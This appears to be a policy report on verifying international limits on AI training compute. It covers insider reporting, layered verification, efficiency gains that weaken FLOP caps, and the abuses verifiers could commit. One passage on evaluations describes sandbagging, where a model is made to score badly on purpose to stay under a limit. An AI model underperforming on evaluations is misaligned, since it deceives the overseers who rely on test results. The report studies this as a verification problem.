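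Nuclear inspectors have also never had to judge what a computer program was for. AI is easier to verify in one respect, because few companies can make advanced chips, whereas uranium comes from many places. Baker concludes that nuclear inspectors have managed problems as hard as those of AI, and is cautiously hopeful that AI can be verified too if researchers first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets.

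### What insiders could reveal

Tips are valuable because a banned training run would need many people, who might report it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in companies' technical papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who might notice something, such as the people who build and maintain data centres.

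A *whistleblower programme* gives insiders a safe way to report a violation. Baker and colleagues would let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, since an engineer cannot spot a false declaration without knowing what it says. Verifiers would meet staff regularly and in person, and could offer anonymity and money. Employees would report privately to the verifier and only on narrow questions, so they would not have to publish anything. MIRI also notes that whistleblowers have been useful in other sensitive industries.

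In an *interview*, the verifier questions employees, who may reveal a violation without meaning to. A team that has invented a weather-forecasting project as a cover story has to agree on its start date, its software and who fixed the bugs, and each person has to remember those details. The IAEA has wide authority to interview people in countries with an Additional Protocol. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to agreed topics. They note that reliable lie detection would make interviews far more powerful, but advise against developing it because governments could easily abuse it.

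How well insider reporting works depends mostly on how many people know about the secret project. If, for illustration, each of them has a 0.5% chance of reporting it while it is under way, the chance that at least one does so is 76% with 287 people and 10% with 20 carefully chosen people.

An authoritarian government can push both numbers down. It can pick a small, loyal team, watch them, punish their families and seat an official beside every interviewee. Regular meetings with every employee offer some protection, because then meeting the inspectors doesn't mark anyone as an informer. But this protects only employees the inspectors know about, and a state could keep the staff of a secret site off every list. Rahman's earlier ratings, high for private groups and low for states, fit this reasoning.

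A secretive company is easier to expose. It can threaten employees with lawsuits or the loss of their shares, and Baker and colleagues cite a report that one leading AI company suppressed whistleblowers. But employees can change jobs, and a court can protect them. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic dangers.

AI may weaken whistleblowing everywhere, because if AI systems take over more of the engineering, a developer will need fewer people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that treaties could require AI engineers to report violations themselves, though someone would then have to check that nobody had trained them not to. Some human staff would probably remain, including managers and data centre crews. Laws and companies already use whistleblower channels for other wrongdoing, but their use as a check on a compute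 limit exists only as a design.

### Do six layers give six chances?

Baker and colleagues combine human sources with the technical methods in six layers:

1. security features inside the AI chips;
2. taps on the network between chips;
3. sensors on the chips, such as power meters, combined with recomputation of declared work;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence, including spies, intercepted messages and hacking.

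Baker and colleagues call their six verification approaches "largely independent" and argue that each, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. They class satellite images, cameras, checks of building plans and inspections for hidden clusters as supplements to the six, because a careful cheat could get around them. But evading these checks can expose the cheat in other ways. For example, a state that put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few firms that know how to do this, and an employee there could report it.

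The value of six layers depends on how independently they fail. Suppose three layers each catch half of all violations. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%. Six such layers would catch 98.4%. But if every violation that escapes one layer also escapes the others, three layers catch 50%, the same as one.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that in one case out of five the cheat has a method that defeats every layer, and that in the other four each layer independently catches 62.5% of violations. Each layer still catches half of all violations. Three layers together catch 76% and six catch just under 80%, but adding more can never raise the total above 80%.

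It is easy to find methods that defeat several layers at once. An undeclared site full of older chips escapes all three technical layers. Baker and colleagues foresee this and would add licence-locked hardware and tracking of chips from the factory, but the gap remains until those measures are widespread. The three human layers can also fail together, because a small, loyal and closely watched team gives whistleblowers, interviewers and spies little to find. The six layers may therefore behave more like two groups. If each group independently caught half of all violations, the two would catch 75%.

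However, defeating a technical layer takes people, and more elaborate tricks take more of them. One person with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a secret change to an existing chip's design, because the process requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A whistleblower may therefore expose a cheat who gets past the chip's defences. This makes the technical and human layers more useful together than the simple multiplication implies, at least for tampering at known sites. It helps less against a secret site whose staff never needed to tamper with anything.

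Baker and colleagues also say that the human layers could start with little preparation, but that people will probably be able to circumvent the technical ones until researchers solve a list of open problems. An agreement signed soon would therefore have about three working layers, and those three share a weakness. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, also treat oversight, technical proof and infrastructure monitoring as complementary, and stress that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need joint testing.

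Baker and colleagues expect provers to trust a third party more than a rival to run the human layers of verification, but a third party would lack the intelligence services of a great power. One compromise is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

### What outsiders could inspect in 2026

A milder form of inspection is under way within individual countries. In January, Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders had no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security were accurate. Four arrangements have since tried to change that or soon will.

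In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. Unlike outside testers of a finished product, embedded evaluators could in principle see a model while it is still training. However, the company controls what they see and can end the arrangement.

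Later that month President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor of controls checks whether a company follows its own procedures, which is different from measuring how much computing went into a model.

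Illinois's frontier-AI law, SB 315, requires audits from 2028. But Illinois sets no limit on the amount of training, so auditors will have no total to confirm and will see training mainly through the developer's records.

The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents, which must describe the training process and the computation used. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model, appoint independent experts and request access, including to the source code. Neither article provides for visits to a data centre. The duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they might not cover a model that a company trained and kept to itself.

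| Arrangement | What an outsider may inspect | Does it reach training? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | What the company agrees to show | Possibly, while it is under way | Designed only when pledged in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, through an external auditor | Only indirectly | Designed only when signed in September 2026 |
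| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law, through audits | Mainly through company records | Designed only until 2028 |
| European Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | Through documents; tests apply to the model | In use since August 2026 |

None of the four looks for training that a company has not disclosed, so they leave the hardest questions of a treaty unresolved. They could still be a starting point. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short study of who carries out arms-control inspections, recommends starting with government oversight of laboratories under bilateral agreements while states prepare a broader institution.

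Baker found the same sequence in nuclear history, where every strong inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors and took decades to reach undeclared sites. It quickly made the changes its existing powers allowed. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer, and some states still have not accepted them.

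## Does a limit on computing limit what a model can do?

An AI agreement would have to change faster than the IAEA has, because a fixed limit on training weakens every year. The methods described so far would establish how many FLOP went into a model, but governments fear what a model can do, such as help someone make a virus, break into computer networks or do the work of AI researchers. FLOP are a fair guide to ability among models trained at about the same time with similar methods, but a poor one over several years.

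OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about the same amount of computation. The later model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Epoch AI describes such gains with a simple product:

> effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If methods have become ten times more efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that used to take 10^25. A verifier can measure the training compute, but chips, cables and power meters don't record the efficiency gain, which comes from better algorithms and data.

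### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Researchers usually estimate gains in training efficiency by picking a level of ability and tracking the fall in the least computation any model needed to reach it. The data are limited because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon get nearly full marks on any one test.

To get round the second problem, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale:

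> expected score = σ(slope × (model's ability − test's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, so a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Each test has its own slope. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fitted 1,324 known scores, then compared how much computation models of similar ability had needed over time. Their main estimate is that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across families of models. Two other analyses of the data gave tenfold and twentyfold. Ho also led an earlier paper, published in 2024, which found a threefold fall each year for pre-training.

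The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates progress of 16× or 60× a year, depending on how the results are averaged, and its forecast for the following year is 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. Catch-up progress is the speed at which followers can reach a level that somebody has already reached, so it is the relevant measure for a state trying to reproduce a known dangerous model under a cap.

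At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. Better data may explain much of the difference between this and the higher estimates, since developers now filter their data heavily and generate some of it with other models. Epoch AI's best guess for all training, including the later stages, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

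The table applies several of these rates to a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. It assumes 40% utilisation, the earlier figure of $41,000 per H100, and a model that still fits in the memory of the smaller clusters.

| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 3,200 | $130 million |
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10^24 | 780 | $32 million |
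| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | 120 | $5 million |
| 6 times | 5 × 10^22 | 15 | $600,000 |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1, for five weeks | $41,000 |

At a rate of six times a year, the cluster shrinks below 16 chips, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. The bottom row is an extrapolation from a few years of noisy data, not a forecast.

A cap might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which today's language models use, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data. Both help more in larger runs. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds,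 developers confined to small runs would gain less from each new idea. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

Small training runs may still be enough to find algorithmic improvements. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing each required. By these estimates, a team limited to eight H100s could have developed half of them. Barnett concludes that computing caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

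### What a count of training FLOP leaves out

Reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training can make a model much more capable with little computation. A verifier can count this computation towards the total, as California's law does, but a small amount of it may still change the model a lot. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that single improvements of this kind usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. A run that stopped just under a limit of 10^24 FLOP could therefore match an older run of 10^25. Companies publish too little about this stage to establish a trend.

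Reasoning models also do better when they run for longer, so a developer who has reached the training limit can still get more ability from a model by using more inference. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sees some protection in this, because perhaps only large clusters that inspectors already monitor could produce a dangerous result that takes a great deal of inference. That protection doesn't cover a model that is dangerous without long reasoning. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s. Barnett therefore argues that governments should prevent the training of any model that is dangerous with little inference, because once it exists they would have to monitor even small clusters, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted.

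In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the computation. That count, as is usual, leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model. Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, so it would matter less if a cap took effect before anyone had trained a dangerous model. But models trained far above MIRI's proposed ceiling already exist, and the draft would let people keep using them. A developer could use one to teach a new model in a run that complied with the cap. Inspectors could refuse to approve such a run above 10^22 FLOP, but they would not see smaller ones.

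AI systems that do research widen the gap in a different way, because they find better training methods using inference, which a cap on training computation does not cover. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000.

Whether such systems already speed up progress is disputed. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch AI's essay predicts that the need for large training runs will slow progress, but it gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year if AI takes over AI research. After such a gain, a single H100 could do the work of a 10^25 FLOP run in three days.

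### Lowering the cap

A cap on computing has to fall as training methods improve to keep limiting what a model can do. Barnett distinguishes two problems. Developers at monitored sites could train a dangerous model within the old limit, so the limit on each run has to fall. Groups with small, unmonitored clusters could also train one, so monitoring has to begin at a smaller cluster size.

Each reduction affects more people. A run that takes 3,200 chips and $130 million of hardware today is feasible mainly for large companies and governments. At 120 chips, many universities and medium-sized firms could carry it out. The verifier would also have to look for sites far smaller than the 10,000-chip data centres that satellites can reliably find.

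More governments would have to take part as well. According to Barnett, most AI chips are still in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. If each reduction in the limit needed a ratified amendment and ratification took two years, methods improving 3-fold a year would improve 9-fold in that time, and methods improving 6-fold a year would improve 36-fold. MIRI's draft avoids some of this delay by letting its technical body adjust the limits.

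The alternative is to slow the improvement by restricting research. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary to hold back AI for more than a few months. Checks on chips would not enforce these restrictions, since half of the improvements in his earlier catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. He suggests registering researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and states may not open classified programmes to inspectors. If AI systems could do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers would achieve much less.

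### Checking the model or the work

Some proposals would more directly check what governments care about. They need different evidence, and the tools for most of them are less developed than those for counting FLOP.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The verifier has to know that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in a trusted execution environment and comparing the tested model's code and weights with those in deployment or training. Today's chips are secure enough for this only if the parties cooperate.

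A model's test score may not show what it can do. A developer whose model must stay below some level of ability has a reason to make it do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list this among the open problems of evaluation. An overall score can also hide a speciality. On Ho and colleagues' scale, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, so a treaty that capped general ability might miss a model unusually good at biology. The result also comes late, since there has to be a model to test. Testing checkpoints during the run would help, but only if the developer stopped before the dangerous ability appeared.

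Two states could agree on the code and data for a training run, then re-run random segments to check that the developer used them. Amodo lists this among the claims its field hopes to verify.

The rule could be narrow. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which developers removed a tiny fraction of the training data and produced a generally capable model that was weak in a chosen field, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous. Companies could show one another that they had left such data out. However, nobody has a robust way to stop a later user from retraining the model on the missing data, and inspecting the code does not reveal which abilities an approved run will produce.

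A limit on the share of chips used for research would require a ledger that divides a company's computing between training, experiments and serving customers. An AI agent designing an experiment and a chatbot answering a customer both run as inference, so a power sensor or a FLOP counter is unlikely to distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require reading what the agents were working on. Fist and colleagues suggest a trusted AI system that reads the confidential records, reports only whether the company has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. They expect a constant contest with people trying to fool it.

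Even a small permitted share would allow a lot of research. One per cent of the 10,000-chip example cluster is 100 chips, more than twelve times what half of Barnett's catalogue required.

**Compliance with a safety case.** A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case before anyone developed or deployed a dangerous system. They chose limits on pre-training in their analysis because the science of AI safety was too immature to support that rule. If a safety case relies on conditions of use, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, the verifier has to monitor every running copy of the model. Their most promising suggestion is to use strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and to monitor it closely.

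| Claim to verify | Evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| This model passed these tests | Attested match between the tested model and the one in use, with the scores | Shown on real hardware, between cooperating parties |
| The developer used the agreed code and data | Hashed training records and re-run segments | Shown on real hardware, at small scale |
| Research uses no more than an agreed share of chips | A verified ledger, plus records of what the inference was for | Designed only |
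| Development and use follow a safety case | Proof of each claim in the case, and monitoring of all copies | Designed only |

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. They made this estimate assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can spread training over many sites. Verification would require special hardware in data centres and a mutually trusted centre like the one Shavit proposed. These would establish what was computed, but not whether an approved computation produces a safe model, which is a scientific question.

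### Proposals to pace automated research

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about AI systems that do AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work. Fist and colleagues try to define the phrase precisely in their report, published the following month by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

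They would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing and staff into safety research, or into making existing AI more widely useful. Their example thresholds include a rate of model improvement and an AI system's discovery of an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and none is an amount of computation. Progress under this arrangement could still be much faster than it is today.

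Such an agreement would not weaken the way a FLOP limit does, but inspectors would have to judge what work was for. Fist and colleagues list mock agreements that teams could practise on. One of the simpler ones is "Only inference is allowed, not pre-training". One of the hardest permits reinforcement learning only if it aims to make a model better aligned with its makers' intentions. They say this rule "may be impossible to verify in principle".

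By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. One proposal for speeding up the work is a consortium of government and industry that would lend equipment to researchers, build a fully verifiable data centre and run a competition. Teams would operate small clusters under a mock agreement and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching others. The consortium's proponents warn that without better tools, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing, since governments would have to resort to mass inspections or shut down data centres.

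### Computing as a first filter

Defenders of compute limits mostly accept that FLOP are only a rough proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart say that the size of pre-training is "sometimes" a proxy for it. Defenders of these limits support them partly because there is nothing better to measure. Chips are easier to check than data or algorithms, and Harack and colleagues expect them to remain necessary however AI methods change. A FLOP threshold also applies before training starts, when the model can't yet be tested.

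A limit would also remove one of the two main sources of growth in effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year. Methods also improve threefold a year, so the effective compute of those runs grows about 15-fold a year. A cap that held would reduce this to threefold.

A compute threshold can also be a useful filter without being exact. Under the EU's law, crossing a threshold leads to tests and reports, so the developer of a harmless model that crosses it has some extra paperwork. The largest training runs tend to reach new abilities first, so regulators who examine those models get some warning of what smaller developers will be able to do later. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run a tenth of the size catches up after about 25 months. If they become six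 times as efficient each year, it catches up after about 15. The threshold therefore needs updating. If it stayed at 10^25 FLOP for three years while efficiency improved sixfold annually, a model just below it could match one trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP today.

A treaty that bans all large runs provides no such warning, because nobody is allowed to train the larger model that would reveal the danger. Safety then depends on the margin between the ceiling and the unknown point at which models become dangerous. Suppose that point is 10^27 FLOP with today's methods and the ceiling is MIRI's 10^24. That thousandfold margin would last a little over six years if methods improved threefold annually, just under four at sixfold and a little over two at twentyfold. Barnett advises acting early, since nobody can say in advance where the dangerous point is.

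## What would verification let its operators see and do?

Lower compute limits and registers of researchers would bring more machines and people under supervision. Whoever ran these checks would learn a lot about other people's laboratories and could interfere with them. Critics of a single AI project object mainly to the power it would concentrate, so verification has to answer the same objection.

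### When proof gives away too much

Arms races cost both sides money, yet states rarely agree to stop them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the other information that inspections reveal. In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon, and another wants to be sure that it isn't doing so. A deal between them must meet two requirements. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating that the first state has no incentive to cheat (the transparency requirement). It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or arm itself (the security requirement).

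If cheating costs almost nothing to attempt, their first requirement simplifies to:

> [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer the state compared with having no deal, and G is what the state gains if it gets the weapon. The bracket is the chance that the cheating becomes known, either because the weapon appears or because monitors find the work first. With invented values of 10% for λ, 10 for S and 40 for G, τ must be at least one-third. If G is 70 instead, τ must be at least two-thirds.

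The security requirement limits how open a state can be. Suppose any monitoring that raises τ above one-half would also expose the state to attack. A deal is then possible when the weapon is worth 40, because τ can lie anywhere between one-third and one-half. When the weapon is worth 70, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the state could accept any amount of it. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would then always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the state could open itself up until any cheating was almost certain to be caught. On this account, whether an agreement is possible depends on how well secrets are protected.

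They support the theory with three groups of cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction prolonged suspicion and contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Motives are hard to establish from archives, and none of these cases involved a technology that ordinary companies used every day.

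How much an inspection reveals depends on what other secrets are kept near the thing inspected. Coe and Vaynman expect fewer problems in a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites than in a closed country where the army owns them. Companies own most American AI data centres, but a single cluster can serve customers, a secret research project and an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would limit what inspectors could learn about those sites.

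### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification interact in AI, so that solving one can make another worse. He considers an agreement that the United States and China will declare every training run above a certain size. A monitor checking it might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what traffic passes between them. Together these facts would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

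The loop runs like this:

1. The prover fears espionage and restricts the data it hands over.
2. The verifier has less evidence, so more doubt remains about compliance.
3. The verifier applies better analysis, including AI, to the data it does have. The same analysis can extract more secrets, perhaps years later from stored copies.
4. The prover assumes the worst about what its data will reveal. Meanwhile, opponents of the agreement in the verifier's country cite the remaining doubt and demand more access, which takes both sides back to the first step.

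A more capable monitor could therefore leave less room for agreement. But in Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis both lets the verifier manage with less access and reveals more secrets through whatever access remains. Daley's conclusion holds only where the second effect is larger, and he does not measure either. His argument is best read as a warning about a possibility, drawn from the history of nuclear talks, where the same dispute happened more slowly.

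Daley also picks a relatively easy case, an agreement that only warns each side of the other's training and lets both continue. A side would gain more by cheating on a cap, so by the inequality above a cap would need closer monitoring and would reach the upper limit on openness sooner.

### Can a one-word answer break the loop?

The obvious remedy is a check that reveals only its result. Harack points out that human inspectors remember whatever they see, but both sides can read a program line by line and confirm that it sends out only the answer. The pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which the non-profit OpenMined helped to run, worked this way. The participants inspected the code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without either side seeing the other's data. Lucid Computing is building software for AI chips that would report only whether a chip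 is training or running a particular model, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*.

This would weaken the loop considerably, because there would be little data left for anyone to analyse, but it would not remove it, because many one-word answers can together reveal a lot. If the verifier could choose a new question each time, it could ask whether a laboratory's total computation was above 5 × 10^23 FLOP, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Twenty answers would narrow the range to about a millionth of its original width. The parties can prevent this by agreeing on the questions in advance and allowing each one only once per run.

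The pattern of answers is harder to hide. If 100,000 chips each report once an hour, the verifier receives 2.4 million answers a day, and gaps in them show which machines have failed and how reliable the site is. Daley warns that the reports may also reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, particularly if an analyst combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. A single daily answer for the whole site would reveal much less, but the verifier would take longer to notice a problem.

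The verifier may also need to keep its tests secret. Harack notes that a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass them. If the questions are secret, the prover can read only the program that runs the test. It has to trust that a "pass" does not also reveal something else to the verifier, such as whether a military model was trained on a particular stolen document.

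The verifier also has to investigate a failed check to find out whether the cause was cheating or a faulty cable, which takes more access than the original check did. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole system could withstand a state adversary. A zero-knowledge proof can limit what its own record reveals, but it cannot determine who should judge ambiguous evidence.

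One-word answers therefore help most at declared sites, where the question is narrow and both sides can agree on it beforehand. They help very little in the search for hidden chips, because no program can report on a building that nobody has declared. The verifier still needs intelligence or the right to enter, and Daley's loop operates there much as he describes.

### What each tool puts in someone's hands

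Espionage is only one of the possible abuses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. The first two give their operator knowledge, and the third gives control over other people's computers. Inspections and registers of people add further powers:

| Tool | Who might hold it | A plausible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | The chip maker, its home government or an international body | Using the list to choose targets for sabotage or air strikes |
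| Logs of what cloud customers run | Cloud companies, and governments that can demand the records | Identifying a dissident group, or learning when a competitor is training |
| Licences that a chip must renew | Whoever signs them: the maker, its home government or several states | Delaying an ally's renewals during a trade dispute |
| Remote shutdown | Whoever holds the command key | Switching off a country's data centres in a crisis |
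| Rights of entry | International inspectors or those of a rival state | Recruiting staff as spies |
| Database of AI researchers | An international body and national governments | Travel bans, threats or pressure to work for the state |

The chip register is the most likely to exist soon, and its first holders would be American. Nvidia's monitoring service already covers some of its customers' chips. Eastland quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's summary of the bills before Congress: "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A chip maker could, for example, use the register to see which customers were leaving their machines idle and might be about to buy from a competitor. Under MIRI's treaty, the register's staff would come from countries that might one day fight each other.

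Cloud companies already record chip type, hours used, network layout and power draw for billing and fraud detection. Identity checks would add the customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. If a group of exiled journalists rented eight H100s to run a translation model, their former government could learn almost nothing about them from the computing totals, but it could identify them if it obtained a copy of the identity record.

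Egan and Heim propose a less intrusive scheme, in which cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40% utilisation, the journalists would take almost ten years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, so a warning at half the ceiling would not affect them for about five years. But to catch a customer who split a large run among several companies, the companies would have to pool their records of customers' identities, creating the kind of database the scheme was meant to avoid.

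Governments already use export licences as leverage. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a House committee approved, by 42 votes to 2, a bill that would require a Commerce Department licence to export or re-export certain chips, or to transfer them within a country. The Trump administration had meanwhile said it would allow sales of the H200 to China, and the President wrote that 25% would go to the United States, turning a control that its supporters justify by national security into a source of revenue.

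A licence inside a chip affects machines that the customer has already bought, whereas an export licence affects the next shipment. If an ally's data centres held 100,000 licensed chips and the licences lapsed, the scheme from RAND researchers that slows chips to 1% of their normal performance would leave the ally with the capacity of 1,000 chips. The licensing body could cause this by delaying the paperwork, without issuing a threat.

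Remote shutdown is faster and blunter. Ansari describes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which combines limits on each chip's total FLOP with licences and a register. Anyone who stole the key to such a system could misuse it as easily as the government that held it. If every chip had the function, the damage would spread well beyond AI laboratories, because Nvidia's processors are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

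A register of the people able to advance frontier AI could be more dangerous than a register of machines, because it would help any intelligence service that wanted to recruit, blackmail or harm those people. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020. A government that wanted to keep its own experts at home could also refuse passports to everyone on the register and cite the treaty as its reason.

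### The dispute over the H20

Suspicion of such functions has already caused one public dispute. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, Fortune (2025) reported. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device.

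The regulator's statement, which China Daily (2025) carried, gave two reasons. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. Neither is evidence that the H20 contained such a function.

Senator Tom Cotton had, however, introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in July the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

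Nvidia denied the allegation at once. By 6 August its chief security officer, David Reber, had published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He wrote that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and he rejected American proposals to add such controls. Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), so his denial may not have reassured Beijing.

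Both sides could have been right on the facts. Reber wrote about controls that can disable a chip remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. A location check uses a chip's advertised ability to sign a statement of its identity, so nothing needs to be hidden, and the owner can refuse to let the chip respond. Nvidia's later monitoring service is likewise a program that customers install themselves. Whether tracking counts as a backdoor depends on whether the owner knows about it and can decline, but an owner who would lose access to new chips by declining has limited choice.

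The bill has since become milder. According to ZDNet Korea (2026, in Korean), the March 2026 version does not force chip makers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and it lets the commerce secretary waive some rules. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which backs the bill, presents location verification and a study of further safeguards as key provisions. A Chinese official who read both accounts would have reason to remain suspicious.

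Beijing may also have had a commercial motive, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The trade continued despite the quarrel, and Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. But a treaty would face the same kind of doubt. A proposal in Congress was enough to make a regulator doubt chips already on the market, and a denial could not settle the matter because outsiders have no established way to search a finished chip for a hidden function. Free Times wrote in June 2026 that China still cited the episode when questioning Western verification technology.

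### Safeguards on the verifier

Researchers have proposed ways to limit most of these powers, and some already exist, though often for a different purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power.

| Safeguard | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Thresholds that leave out ordinary users | In use in AI laws, at high levels of computation |
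| Checks that reveal only a result | Shown on real hardware, between cooperating parties |
| Designs that both sides can inspect | Open-source security processors exist; designed only for AI chips with such a processor |
| Keys split among several parties | Designed only for AI chips |
| No remote shutdown | In use, if Nvidia's account of its chips is right |
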